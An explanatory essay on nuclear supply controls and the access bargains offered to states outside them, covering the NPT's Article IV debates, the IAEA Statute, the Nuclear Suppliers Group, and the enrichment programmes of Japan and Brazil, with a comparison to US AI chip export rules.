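# Access to Peaceful Technology in Exchange for Nuclear Supply Controls, and the Comparison with AI Chip Export Rules

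## Nuclear supply controls and what was offered to the states outside them

Nuclear supply controls are rules that states producing nuclear material and equipment use to decide who may buy it and on what conditions. Since the 1950s, these producers have offered help with reactors, fuel and training to states that accept the restrictions and, usually, inspections. The offers have included a treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy, promises of continued fuel deliveries, reserve stocks of fuel, and deals in which a state agrees not to enrich uranium. It is disputed whether these offers persuaded the receiving states that the controls deserved to be followed. Some may have complied because they had nowhere else to buy, or because they never wanted a bomb. The same doubt now applies to American rules that restrict AI chip exports by country.

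### From ore to fuel, and from fuel to bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own, and most power reactors need a higher share of it than natural uranium contains. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes four steps in making fuel. A mill concentrates the ore into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas, and a fabrication plant makes solid fuel from the result.

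Enrichment is the step that raises proliferation concerns. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, cylinders with rotors that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

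Nothing in the physics marks a point where fuel-making ends. Light-water reactors, the type that dominates nuclear electricity today, run on uranium at about 5 percent uranium-235 or a little below. Weapon designers want more than 90 percent. To get from one to the other an operator carries on with the same process, and the remaining distance is shorter than the percentages suggest. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), worked through the arithmetic. The raw material needed follows from the fact that atoms of each isotope have to go somewhere:

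feed ÷ product = (xp − xt) ÷ (xf − xt)

Here xp is the share of uranium-235 in the product, xf the share in the feed, and xt the share in the waste. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, one kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium takes (0.93 − 0.003) ÷ (0.007 − 0.003), or about 232 kilograms of natural uranium. By the time the material has reached 5 percent, the plant has discarded all but 19.7 of those 232 kilograms as waste.

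Most of the effort also comes before the 5 percent mark, though effort drops less steeply than the amount of material. Engineers measure the effort of sorting heavy atoms from light ones in separative work units. Producing those 19.7 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium takes 143.6 units, and turning them into one kilogram of bomb material takes only 58 more. A state that has made only this reactor fuel has therefore done 71 percent of the work needed for the bomb material.

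By Holdren's figures, a large reactor needs about 146,000 units of enrichment a year, the output of some 2,900 modern centrifuges. A crude gun-type bomb needs about 10,000. The same centrifuges could therefore, in principle, produce material for around fifteen such bombs a year, or about twice as many of the more efficient implosion type.

The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, writes in *Uranium Enrichment* that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to reach at least 90 percent. That is a fair point about a commercial plant, whose operator would have to rearrange the machines in front of inspectors. It is less reassuring when a government owns the machines and later decides to make weapons. Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Holdren estimates that enriching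 all of it to 93 percent would have taken about 1,500 units of enrichment work, roughly one percent of what Iran's single power reactor uses in a year.

A second route to a bomb uses plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Spent fuel is about 96 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 3 percent waste, according to the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear plants. A reprocessing plant separates these chemically, and the plutonium can then be used in reactor fuel or in a weapon. Reactors that run on natural uranium, such as the Canadian Candu, don't need enrichment but still produce plutonium. Holdren considers reprocessing harder, more dangerous and more difficult to hide than enrichment.

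Controls fall mainly on enrichment and reprocessing, and much less on reactors. A country that buys a reactor, imports its fuel and sends the spent fuel back gets electricity but very little that would help it build a bomb. Russia supplies Iran's reactor at Bushehr on those terms. The buyer depends on a foreign government, which decides each year whether the next load of fuel arrives. Having its own enrichment plant would end that dependence but also give the country the option of making weapons, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two its government wants. Holdren thinks Iran probably had several motives, including a hedge against a Russian cutoff.

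### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers' group

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others get them. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

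The course chapter *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* describes the compromise behind the treaty as a "Grand Bargain" in which most states renounce the bomb and the five that have it commit to pursuing disarmament. Article IV separately covers peaceful technology. These two promises are easily confused when a government complains that it got too little out of the treaty, so it is worth checking which one each complaint is about.

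The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes nuclear energy and polices its use. The policing is called safeguards. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they find on site, take samples, and install cameras and seals. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. Of these, 144 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities.

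The protocol makes a real difference to what inspectors can confirm. In a statement on its 2024 results, which Energy Jobline (2025) reposted, the agency listed 31 states with comprehensive safeguards but no protocol. For those states, it could conclude only that declared material was still in peaceful use.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of 48 governments that agree on common conditions for their nuclear exports. It is not a treaty body. By its own account, it grew out of meetings among exporters after 1974, when India, which was not one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, exploded a device and showed that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused. The participants adopt guidelines by consensus. The guidelines have no legal force of their own; each government writes them into its national law and decides on its own export licences. Governments outside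 the group can read the guidelines but have no vote on them.

For most governments outside the NSG, exclusion means that they do not help write the rules. Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria belong to the treaty, have renounced nuclear weapons, and buy what they need under conditions that other governments drafted. States outside the group can later join, as Argentina did in 1994, South Africa in 1995, Brazil in 1996 and Mexico in 2012.

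India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Inspectors there check only particular facilities and materials, not the rest of the nuclear programme. Because these governments never made the promise the treaty requires, they have no claim to what the treaty offers in exchange. A large part of the purpose of the NSG's controls is to keep technology out of their uninspected plants.

Suppliers also doubt the word of some treaty members, and Iran is the clearest current case. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared, and the agency's Director General reported in 2025 that the agency had been seeking explanations since. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and in November 2026 it told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead under American threats of further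 attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Yet Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, and inspectors visited it that September. The NSG has had a rule for such treaty members since 1994. A supplier should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it will not contribute to proliferation, because treaty membership alone may not guarantee that, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *About the NSG*.

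The weight of a state's complaint about access depends on which of these positions the state is in. Indonesia joined the treaty and accepted inspections, so nobody can dismiss its objections by saying it refused either one.

### What counts as an access bargain

An access bargain is an arrangement in which excluded states accept a restriction, and usually inspection, in return for promised access to peaceful uses of the technology. A government that wants a power reactor enters an access bargain if it accepts a restriction, such as opening all its nuclear sites to inspectors, at least partly because of the access it expects. If it pays for the reactor and owes nothing further, the arrangement is a purchase, and if a richer country provides the reactor cheaply and asks for no commitment, it is aid.

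Deals made under threat are harder to distinguish from bargains. A government that gives up enrichment to avoid sanctions or bombing may get a reactor in the same agreement, so the two can look the same on paper. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a state that refuses. A state that only goes without the supplier's technology has turned down a bargain, perhaps a harsh one, but if it can also expect punishment, the deal rests at least partly on threat.

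The distinction between a threat and an offer works fairly well until one asks what the state was entitled to at the start. Suppose all the exporters agree to stop selling, then offer to resume sales to any state that accepts inspection. The buyer gains only in comparison with a refusal that the sellers themselves organised. People who think every state has a right to buy will see a threat, while those who think owners may sell to whomever they like will see an offer. No definition can settle which starting point is right, and much of the diplomatic quarrel over nuclear exports is about that question.

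### Legitimacy and compliance

In their widely used paper *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to reward compliance or penalize noncompliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. States can follow a rule for years without holding that belief. The paper is about the normative sense, but the historical question about supply controls is mainly sociological because it concerns what the excluded states believed. From here on, "legitimacy" refers to the sociological sense unless otherwise stated.

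Both senses differ from self-interest and from fear. Buchanan and Keohane explain the difference through what they call content-independent reasons. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless, because of where the rule came from. By analogy, a government that accepts the suppliers' rules as legitimate will put up with an inconvenient one, while a government that only finds the rules useful will drop any that don't serve its interests. Support based on legitimacy should also last longer, the essay argues, because interests shift and threats lose their credibility.

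Signing a treaty does not prove that a state believes in it either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak state's participation in a body such as the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary", because it would lose so much by staying out. On this view, the fact that nearly every state has joined the NPT is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. It is still some evidence, because a country with no nuclear industry might have lost little by staying out.

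Their own standard has three main criteria. An institution should not persist in serious injustices, it should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver better, and its conduct should match its declared procedures and goals, which they call integrity. They weigh these criteria together, so an institution can fall short on one and still have a claim to support. Integrity bears most directly on access bargains. They say the WTO's claim to legitimacy would suffer if it professed to spread the gains from trade to all its members while its policies kept the weaker ones from those gains. The same would apply to a nuclear regime that promised technology and then failed to supply it.

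Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, criticizes the standard, including its reliance on the continuing consent of democratic states. The distinction between believing in a rule and merely obeying it does not depend on whether that criticism is right.

Trade statistics do not show what states believe, so the evidence has to be indirect. It can come from moments when compliance became harder or another seller offered easier terms, and from the wording of complaints. Buchanan and Keohane observe that someone who thinks an institution is legitimate but flawed will try to reform it, while someone who thinks it illegitimate will want to be rid of it. In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers were pressing for a bill to leave the NPT. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported that many of them argued that staying in would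 "bring nothing but losses". Members were still debating exit in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Lawmakers who make this argument are treating membership as a transaction that no longer benefits them, but this does not show whether they ever thought of it as anything more. After two rounds of bombing, their argument would also be a poor guide to what other excluded states think.

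### Five tests for an offer of access

The terms of an offer are easier to examine than the beliefs of the people who receive it. Five questions can be used to identify features of an offer that could give an excluded state a reason other than convenience or fear to accept a control.

1. **Is access a right or a favour?** A state with a right can complain of a breach when a supplier turns it down. A state that depends on favour can only ask again.
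2. **Are the conditions known in advance?** If they are, a government can decide to meet them and plan a power programme around the result. If a supplier can add conditions later, meeting the present ones buys little.
3. **Who decides?** The seller may judge each request alone, or a group of sellers, or a body in which buyers also vote.
4. **Are like states treated alike?** Different treatment is easier to defend when it follows conduct, such as blocking inspectors, than when it follows friendship with the supplier.
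5. **Can the supplier withdraw the offer at will?** A reactor runs for decades, and the restriction a state accepts may well be permanent. If the supplier can leave whenever it likes, only one side has bound itself.

The NSG rejects the charge that its guidelines discriminate, arguing that its own participants import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as anyone else. That is a respectable answer on equal treatment, but it does not address who makes the decisions.

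### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA Statute

The first large offer came in *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), US President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower admitted that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge held by a few nations would eventually reach others, "possibly all others", so secrecy could not work as a control for long. He proposed instead that the leading atomic powers give part of their stocks of uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

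Eisenhower's speech named no promise that recipients would have to make, and he counted it as an advantage that the plan could start before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection. The plan restrained the donors, whose military stockpiles would shrink as they contributed. By the definition above, it was closer to aid than to an access bargain.

The IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. It set conditions on help that had been offered without them three years before the signing. A member that wants the agency's help with a project applies to its Board of Governors. If the Board approves, the member promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards on the project, with inspectors who have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material.

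Access on these terms is largely discretionary. Members may request assistance, and the Board must consider each request, taking account of the needs of "under-developed areas", but it has no duty to grant any. Members also have no duty to supply fissionable material, and contribute only such quantities "as they deem advisable".

The Statute gives better advance notice. It lists what the Board must weigh, including the project's usefulness, the applicant's plans and funds, its safety standards, and whether it could get the materials some other way. The list is open-ended, though, since its last item is "such other matters as may be relevant". The Statute also bars the agency from attaching political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute.

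Decision-making at the agency is shared considerably more widely than Eisenhower's speech proposed. He wanted the powers "principally involved" to work out the details in private conversations, but the commission that prepared the agency's launch included Brazil and India alongside the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the current Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, together with the most advanced member of any region that those ten leave out. A conference of all members elects another 22 governors under regional quotas. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority settles most matters. The technology holders are guaranteed seats, but they have no veto, and the elected governors always outnumber them. Excluded states have never had a comparable say in the NSG.

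The Statute declares the "sovereign equality" of all members, and any member that takes on an agency project gives the same undertakings, but the burden falls on recipients. A supplier that never asks the agency for help does not have to admit inspectors to its own plants. To prevent stockpiling, the agency may require a recipient to deposit with it any plutonium or other fissionable material beyond what the recipient's reactors and research need, while a supplier may keep the material it has pledged in its own stores until someone needs it.

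The provisions on withdrawal limit a supplier's power to cut off a particular customer. Each supplier decides how much material to pledge and gives notice of the amount for a year at a time. Once it has made material available, it must deliver it "without delay" to whichever member the agency names, and it cannot choose the project that receives it. It therefore cannot single out one customer and stop deliveries because of an unrelated dispute. The agency can cut off a recipient for breaking the rules, but only after the Board has found a breach and allowed a reasonable time to correct it. The main promise of a bank was that it put an institution between the state that owned the fuel and the state that needed it.

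Suppliers never filled the agency's fuel bank. The United States and other exporters preferred bilateral agreements, which let them choose their partners and set the terms. The Statute allowed this because it made contributions to the bank voluntary. The agency came to provide inspections and technical assistance, but it had no large stock of fuel to distribute. Safeguards, which bound recipients, became routine, while the part of the arrangement that would have bound suppliers was largely never put into practice. A country that built a reactor in those years usually depended for its fuel on a single foreign government, which could change its mind about supplying it.

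### Advanced AI chips

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, with very fast memory placed close beside it. Developers link thousands of these chips together to train and run AI models. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the largest share, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs. Two South Korean firms and one American firm dominate the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with leverage over one of these companies can keep a buyer from getting the best chips, and the United States has some leverage over nearly all of them because American software and tools are used throughout the supply chain. Like centrifuges, the chips serve peaceful and military users equally well, but they have no counterpart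 to the 5 percent enrichment line that an inspector could measure to tell one use from the other. A reactor needs fresh fuel, whereas a chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a supplier who regrets a sale can withhold the next generation of chips but cannot stop the delivered ones from working by cutting off supplies.

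## The right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV

The IAEA's Statute lets members ask for nuclear help without giving them a right to receive it. The drafters of the NPT used the word "right" twelve years after governments signed the Statute, and governments have argued ever since about what it is a right to. This determines whether a supplier that refuses a sale has broken a promise. Many developing countries think Article IV covers every step from ore to fuel, including enrichment. A group of mostly American analysts thinks it excludes anything inspectors cannot reliably monitor. The US government has maintained that no supplier has to sell, whatever the right covers.

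### The wording, phrase by phrase

Article IV has two paragraphs, one about what a state may do for itself and one about what the parties owe each other. Under the first, no one may read the treaty as changing the "inalienable right" that every party has to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. The treaty therefore preserves an existing right rather than creating one. Goodman (2026), who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, traces that right in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* to the broader right of sovereign states to use natural resources in their own interest.

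Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable", an unusual word in an arms control treaty. The word comes from declarations of human rights and usually means that the holder cannot give the right away. Italy's delegate called the article an attempt to codify a new human right, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the standard negotiating history. Shaker was himself a member of the Egyptian delegation. Read literally, "inalienable" would cast doubt on any agreement in which a state renounces enrichment. The usual answer is that a state can agree not to exercise a right it still has.

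The right applies "without discrimination", a phrase that Romania wanted to strengthen by adding "on a basis of equality". Canada replied that the phrase already meant this. Neither the proposal nor the reply settled what kind of unequal treatment the phrase rules out. A government without enrichment can point to others that have it as evidence of discrimination, and a supplier can answer that it treats all states with the same record alike.

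The right must also be exercised "in conformity with Articles I and II". In Article I the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else make a nuclear weapon. In Article II the other states promise not to make one or seek help in doing so. The scope of the right therefore depends on where making a weapon begins. In 1966 Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She thought that banning only the final assembly would be too late and that policing laboratory research would be too intrusive. She asked whether the negotiators could find a point in between, but they never wrote one into the treaty.

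In the second paragraph, all parties "undertake to facilitate", and have the right to join in, "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Suppliers cite the word "possible" to limit this duty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were able to, and that what they got in return might be a factor.

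Article IV also obliges parties "in a position to do so" to cooperate in contributing to peaceful nuclear applications elsewhere, with due consideration for "the developing areas of the world". No list exists for either group. Shaker concludes that being in a position to contribute is relative, so a country like Italy could owe help to a poorer state while expecting it from the United States. He suggested treating countries with an approved UN development programme as the developing areas.

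Article IV directs help with peaceful nuclear energy "especially" to non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, so other states can receive it too. In 1969 a senator asked Secretary of State William Rogers whether the treaty distinguished between signatories and non-signatories for nuclear cooperation. Rogers did not think it did, though a colleague quickly added that members might find cooperation easier to get. This weakens Article IV as an access bargain, because a state that can get the help without joining has little reason to accept the treaty's restrictions in order to get it.

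### How the article got into the treaty

Neither the American draft of August 1965 nor the Soviet draft of September 1965 dealt with peaceful uses. That fits Dane Swango's argument, summarised in Miller (2015), that the superpowers wanted the treaty mainly to keep West Germany and India from getting the bomb. British officials, too, worried much more about nuclear sharing within NATO and about inspections than about peaceful uses. The demand for access to peaceful technology came from the states that were being asked to forgo nuclear weapons.

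The right in Article IV grew out of a dispute over peaceful nuclear explosives. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and in August 1966 the United States raised the subject at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where the treaty was being negotiated. Only the nuclear-weapon states were to have such devices. Shaker recounts that other governments began to fear that if the treaty reserved one peaceful technology for those five states, more would follow. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told the Bundestag in April 1967 that the country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful nuclear energy, and that its future as a modern industrial state depended on this.

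Mexico supplied the first concrete ideas for the article in March 1967, and the Americans conceded that it derived from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the committee, then included an article on peaceful uses in the identical drafts they presented that August. A side-by-side comparison shows how the article grew over the next nine months.

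| Draft | A state's own programme | Exchange between states | Help for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September 1965 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 24 August 1967 | Inalienable right, with both qualifications | Right to take part in exchanging information | Right to contribute |
| 18 January 1968 | Same words, in a separate paragraph | Now "scientific and technological" information | Parties in a position to do so "shall" cooperate in contributing |
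| 31 May 1968 | Unchanged | Parties undertake to facilitate the exchange, which now includes equipment and materials | Consideration for developing areas added |

Mexico had proposed a stronger text that gave parties able to help a "duty to contribute". Its delegate called this a true legal obligation but admitted that in practice much would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. Canada feared having to meet every request it received. Britain thought some countries might expect "to receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce", and the United States found the duty too sweeping. The compromise wording, "co-operate in contributing", is weaker than a plain promise to contribute.

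Nigeria asked for the words "undertake to facilitate" in Article IV. Its delegate did not see how countries could use a right to take part in an exchange unless those with something to exchange had promised to take part. The United States at first saw no need for the change but accepted it in the spring of 1968. Its representative at the UN then described the sharing of nuclear technology as both a right of the non-nuclear states and "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute. Chile proposed the reference to developing areas, arguing that without it the countries that already had the most would get even more.

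Italy had the most practical worry, which was fuel supply. It had almost no coal, had struggled to get German coal during the Second World War, and was building reactors whose fuel came mainly from the United States. In August 1967 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers regularly transfer bomb material to the other states at a reduced price, with part of the proceeds going to a UN fund. The committee praised the idea but never seriously examined it. Italy then asked for a separate paragraph on the supply of nuclear materials and equipment, because governments had to be able to rely on that supply at all times.

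Italy got the words "equipment" and "materials" into the treaty, and the assurance it wanted into the UN General Assembly resolution commending the treaty to governments. The resolution stated that all signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials, along with equipment for processing and producing them. But a General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind suppliers, so nobody could enforce the assurance.

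The negotiators rejected other requests. Brazil tried twice to have the right also cover nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Spain's proposal that Article IV refer specifically to the entire technology of reactors and fuels also failed.

### A right to the whole fuel cycle

The broadest reading of Article IV treats enrichment and reprocessing like any other peaceful activity. It rests on three premises:

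1. The first paragraph protects the production of nuclear energy as well as its use, and excludes no stage of the fuel cycle.
2. The limits it sets are Articles I and II, which forbid making, acquiring or helping to make nuclear weapons.
3. Enriching uranium for a reactor, with inspectors present, is not making a weapon.

It follows that a state that enriches under inspection is exercising its right. Some governments add a fourth premise from the second paragraph, that all parties undertook to facilitate exchange, and conclude that a supplier violates the treaty if it withholds enrichment technology from such a state. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes a statement of this permissive view in which suppliers must presume that a buyer's purpose is peaceful and may refuse help only once it is clearly established that the buyer will use it to make weapons.

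The record supports the third premise well. In 1967, Switzerland asked for confirmation that the ban on manufacture did not cover civil enrichment. The Americans declined to define manufacture in general, but said that neither enrichment nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would in itself violate Article II if done under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Goodman considers such statements authoritative because the two superpowers wrote the text and decided together which amendments to accept.

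Iran has never been the only state to read Article IV broadly. In a working paper for the 2026 review conference, the treaty's Non-Aligned members asserted each party's sovereign right to define its energy policy, "including fuel-cycle policies" (Pandey 2026, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*). Similar language dates back to a 1978 UN special session on disarmament. In 2004, when President George W. Bush asked states without fuel-making plants to forgo them, Australia, Canada and South Africa were among those that would not give up the option.

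The rejected amendments count against these arguments. Some governments wanted the treaty to mention fuel technology or guarantee supply, but the negotiators refused to add that wording. It is therefore hard to argue that the text already covers fuel technology or guarantees supply.

Defenders of the broad reading can reply that the proposals from Mexico, Italy and Spain concerned what others would have to share or supply, and that refusing to create a duty to sell centrifuges is different from forbidding a state to build its own. This reply seems right, but it supports only the first three premises. The fourth, about withholding, is very close to what Mexico asked for and failed to obtain.

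### A right limited by what inspectors can watch

A rival reading of Article IV starts from the treaty's purpose. *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski 2010) collects work by the main advocates of this reading, including the lawyer Eldon Greenberg and the analyst Robert Zarate.

Greenberg's argument begins with the word "assist" in Article I. A supplier can assist a state in getting a bomb without handing over a finished one. Supplying separated plutonium may leave the recipient days or hours from a weapon, and Greenberg thinks this can count as forbidden help even if the recipient labels the plutonium reactor fuel. Greenberg also relies on the assumptions of the 1960s, when people expected plutonium to become an ordinary commercial fuel and the US Senate approved the treaty in the hope that inspections, which were doubtful at the time, would improve. Greenberg would presume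 that an activity serves a weapons purpose if it is dangerous, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be inspected effectively.

Zarate reaches a similar conclusion from the treaty's text. Because inspections under Article III exist to verify that states keep their promises, Zarate argues, conforming to Articles I and II must include being open to effective inspection. Zarate also connects "without discrimination" to the treaty's preamble, which refers to sharing the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology. On this reading, suppliers may withhold a technology if they provide its benefits in some other way.

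Advocates of a narrower reading of Article IV have a favourite precedent in peaceful nuclear explosives, which Brazil wanted. Under Article V of the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states could receive the benefits of peaceful explosions but not the devices. According to Sokolski, there turned out to be no benefits, because cleaning up the radioactive debris cost more than using ordinary explosives would have. No state applied for the service, and over time governments came to treat any nuclear test as illegitimate. Sokolski infers that the parties can narrow their understanding of what counts as a peaceful use when experience counts against it, and that they should do so for enrichment and reprocessing.

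The explosives example also weakens the argument, though. It shows that the negotiators could keep a peaceful technology from non-nuclear-weapon states when they wanted to. They did so openly, in a separate article, and wrote nothing comparable about enrichment. They also knew about the danger. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that US officials warned at the time that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty and then withdraw. The United States went ahead with the treaty despite these warnings.

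In the 2011 book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the international lawyer Daniel Joyner argues more generally that the nuclear-weapon states have put non-proliferation above the treaty's other two aims, peaceful energy and disarmament, without a legal basis. In Joyner's view, they have used that ranking to justify conditions on civilian supply.

Greenberg's side answers that Articles I and II take priority under the treaty's text, because Article IV is subject to them and nothing makes them subject to Article IV. Greenberg also points out that the Americans said enrichment was not a violation "per se", which left room to judge particular cases by their facts. This reply is strong against a state that hides facilities or enriches with no reactor to fuel. It is much weaker as an argument that the right excludes a whole technology for every state, including those that inspectors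 have no reason to suspect.

### A liberty that binds no seller

Lawyers distinguish between a liberty and a claim. Anyone is at liberty to open a bakery, but the baker has no claim that obliges a particular miller to sell them flour. The official American reading of Article IV is roughly that it protects a liberty but creates no claim on any supplier.

Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, set out the US government's reading of the article at that year's review conference. Ford argued that the words "fullest possible" imply that cooperation may have limits, and that the treaty does not require any state to share a particular technology with another. Suppliers also have duties under Article I, so they have to judge whether a sale might help someone build a bomb. Ford therefore concluded that no party has to cooperate with any given state, and that export controls, suppliers' guidelines and sanctions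 are all consistent with Article IV. Spring (2006), in *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, made the same point to Congress more bluntly, saying that nuclear energy is not an entitlement.

The negotiating record supports this reading. Goodman reports that the Americans told other delegations the promise to facilitate exchange would not override existing laws or export controls. The Atomic Energy Commission assured the Senate that the article would not compel the United States to meet all requests. Other governments understood this. India saw no binding commitment in the article, and Ireland's delegate called it "no absolute guarantee".

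Ford did change the emphasis in one respect. In the 1960s American officials volunteered that safeguarded enrichment was permissible. In 2005 Ford said that the treaty did not address whether states in good standing had a right to the full fuel cycle. Both statements can be true, since a state may be free to do something that no text names as its right, but a government that had heard both could still think the American position had changed.

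Nigeria's old question is still the best objection. If every supplier may refuse any buyer for its own reasons, the words "undertake to facilitate" seem to have no effect, and lawyers are reluctant to read a treaty in a way that makes one of its promises meaningless. The Non-Aligned countries have pressed the point for decades, condemning the "monopolistic policies" of nuclear suppliers at Havana in 1979 and later objecting to "politically motivated restrictions" on developing countries.

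The United States answers that the promise in Article IV is a general one and should be judged by the overall record. Goodman reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Goodman also reports that six countries had nuclear power in 1968 and more than 30 have it now. Ford counted 21 American agreements that allowed exports of reactors and fuel to 45 treaty members.

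These numbers refute the claim that suppliers gave nothing. They are weaker evidence that the treaty caused the assistance. Goodman credits the treaty with attracting extra donations, but the IAEA gave assistance before the treaty existed and does not limit it to treaty members. A rising total also does not address the complaint of a government that wanted a particular plant and could not buy it.

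### Japan and Brazil

Both countries enrich uranium inside the treaty with no weapons of their own, so any reading of Article IV has to account for them.

Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. O'Mahoney (2020) connects the late ratifications by Japan, Italy and South Korea with India's 1974 nuclear test, which spurred on the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada. Japan had a pilot enrichment unit by the end of the 1970s and has had a commercial centrifuge plant at Rokkasho since 1992. It imports most of its energy and has always presented making its own nuclear fuel as a way to secure its supply. It accepts full inspection, including under the additional protocol.

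In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and fuel-making technology, including an enrichment process, from West Germany. Brazil was outside the treaty and had no claim under Article IV, so the sale was a commercial decision by West Germany. The German process disappointed, and the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in a programme closed to international inspectors. Brazil already had enrichment technology when it joined the treaty in 1998. It had also opened all its nuclear material to inspection, under an agreement signed with Argentina and the IAEA in 1991. It has not accepted the additional protocol, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over screens that hid its centrifuges from inspectors.

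Both programmes are lawful under the full-cycle reading, and other governments have treated them as lawful. Sokolski acknowledges that Japan, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa and even the United States took the broad view of the right.

Japan's program is harder to reconcile with the purpose-limited reading. Sokolski suggests asking whether an activity is profitable and whether inspectors could detect a diversion in time. On the second question, Japan's reprocessing is a bigger problem than its enrichment. The plant it has spent decades building at Rokkasho is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If that fuel is 1 percent plutonium, it contains 8 tonnes of plutonium, and a measurement error of only 1 percent would leave 80 kilograms unaccounted for each year, even if the plant were run honestly. That is enough for about ten bombs, by the IAEA's estimate of roughly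 8 kilograms per bomb. Inspectors also use cameras, seals and surprise visits, so this does not mean that much plutonium could disappear unnoticed, but the accounts alone could not rule it out.

Whether the enrichment programmes are worthwhile depends on what counts as a benefit. On price alone, the world doesn't need another small plant because it already has surplus enrichment capacity. Japan and Brazil would say that their programmes give them independence from foreign suppliers, which Italy also wanted in 1968. Zarate's principle that states should receive the benefits of a technology does not specify whether independence is one of those benefits.

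The larger difficulty for the narrower reading is how governments have behaved. Under the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, later practice that shows the parties' agreement counts as evidence of what the text means. Japan has enriched uranium under inspection for decades, and the other parties have not found this to be a breach. Sokolski replies that this tolerance grew out of a hope in the 1970s that inspectors could safeguard enrichment plants, and that the parties could change their minds again, as they did about peaceful nuclear explosions. They could, but until they do, the narrower reading is better understood as a proposal for what the treaty should come to mean.

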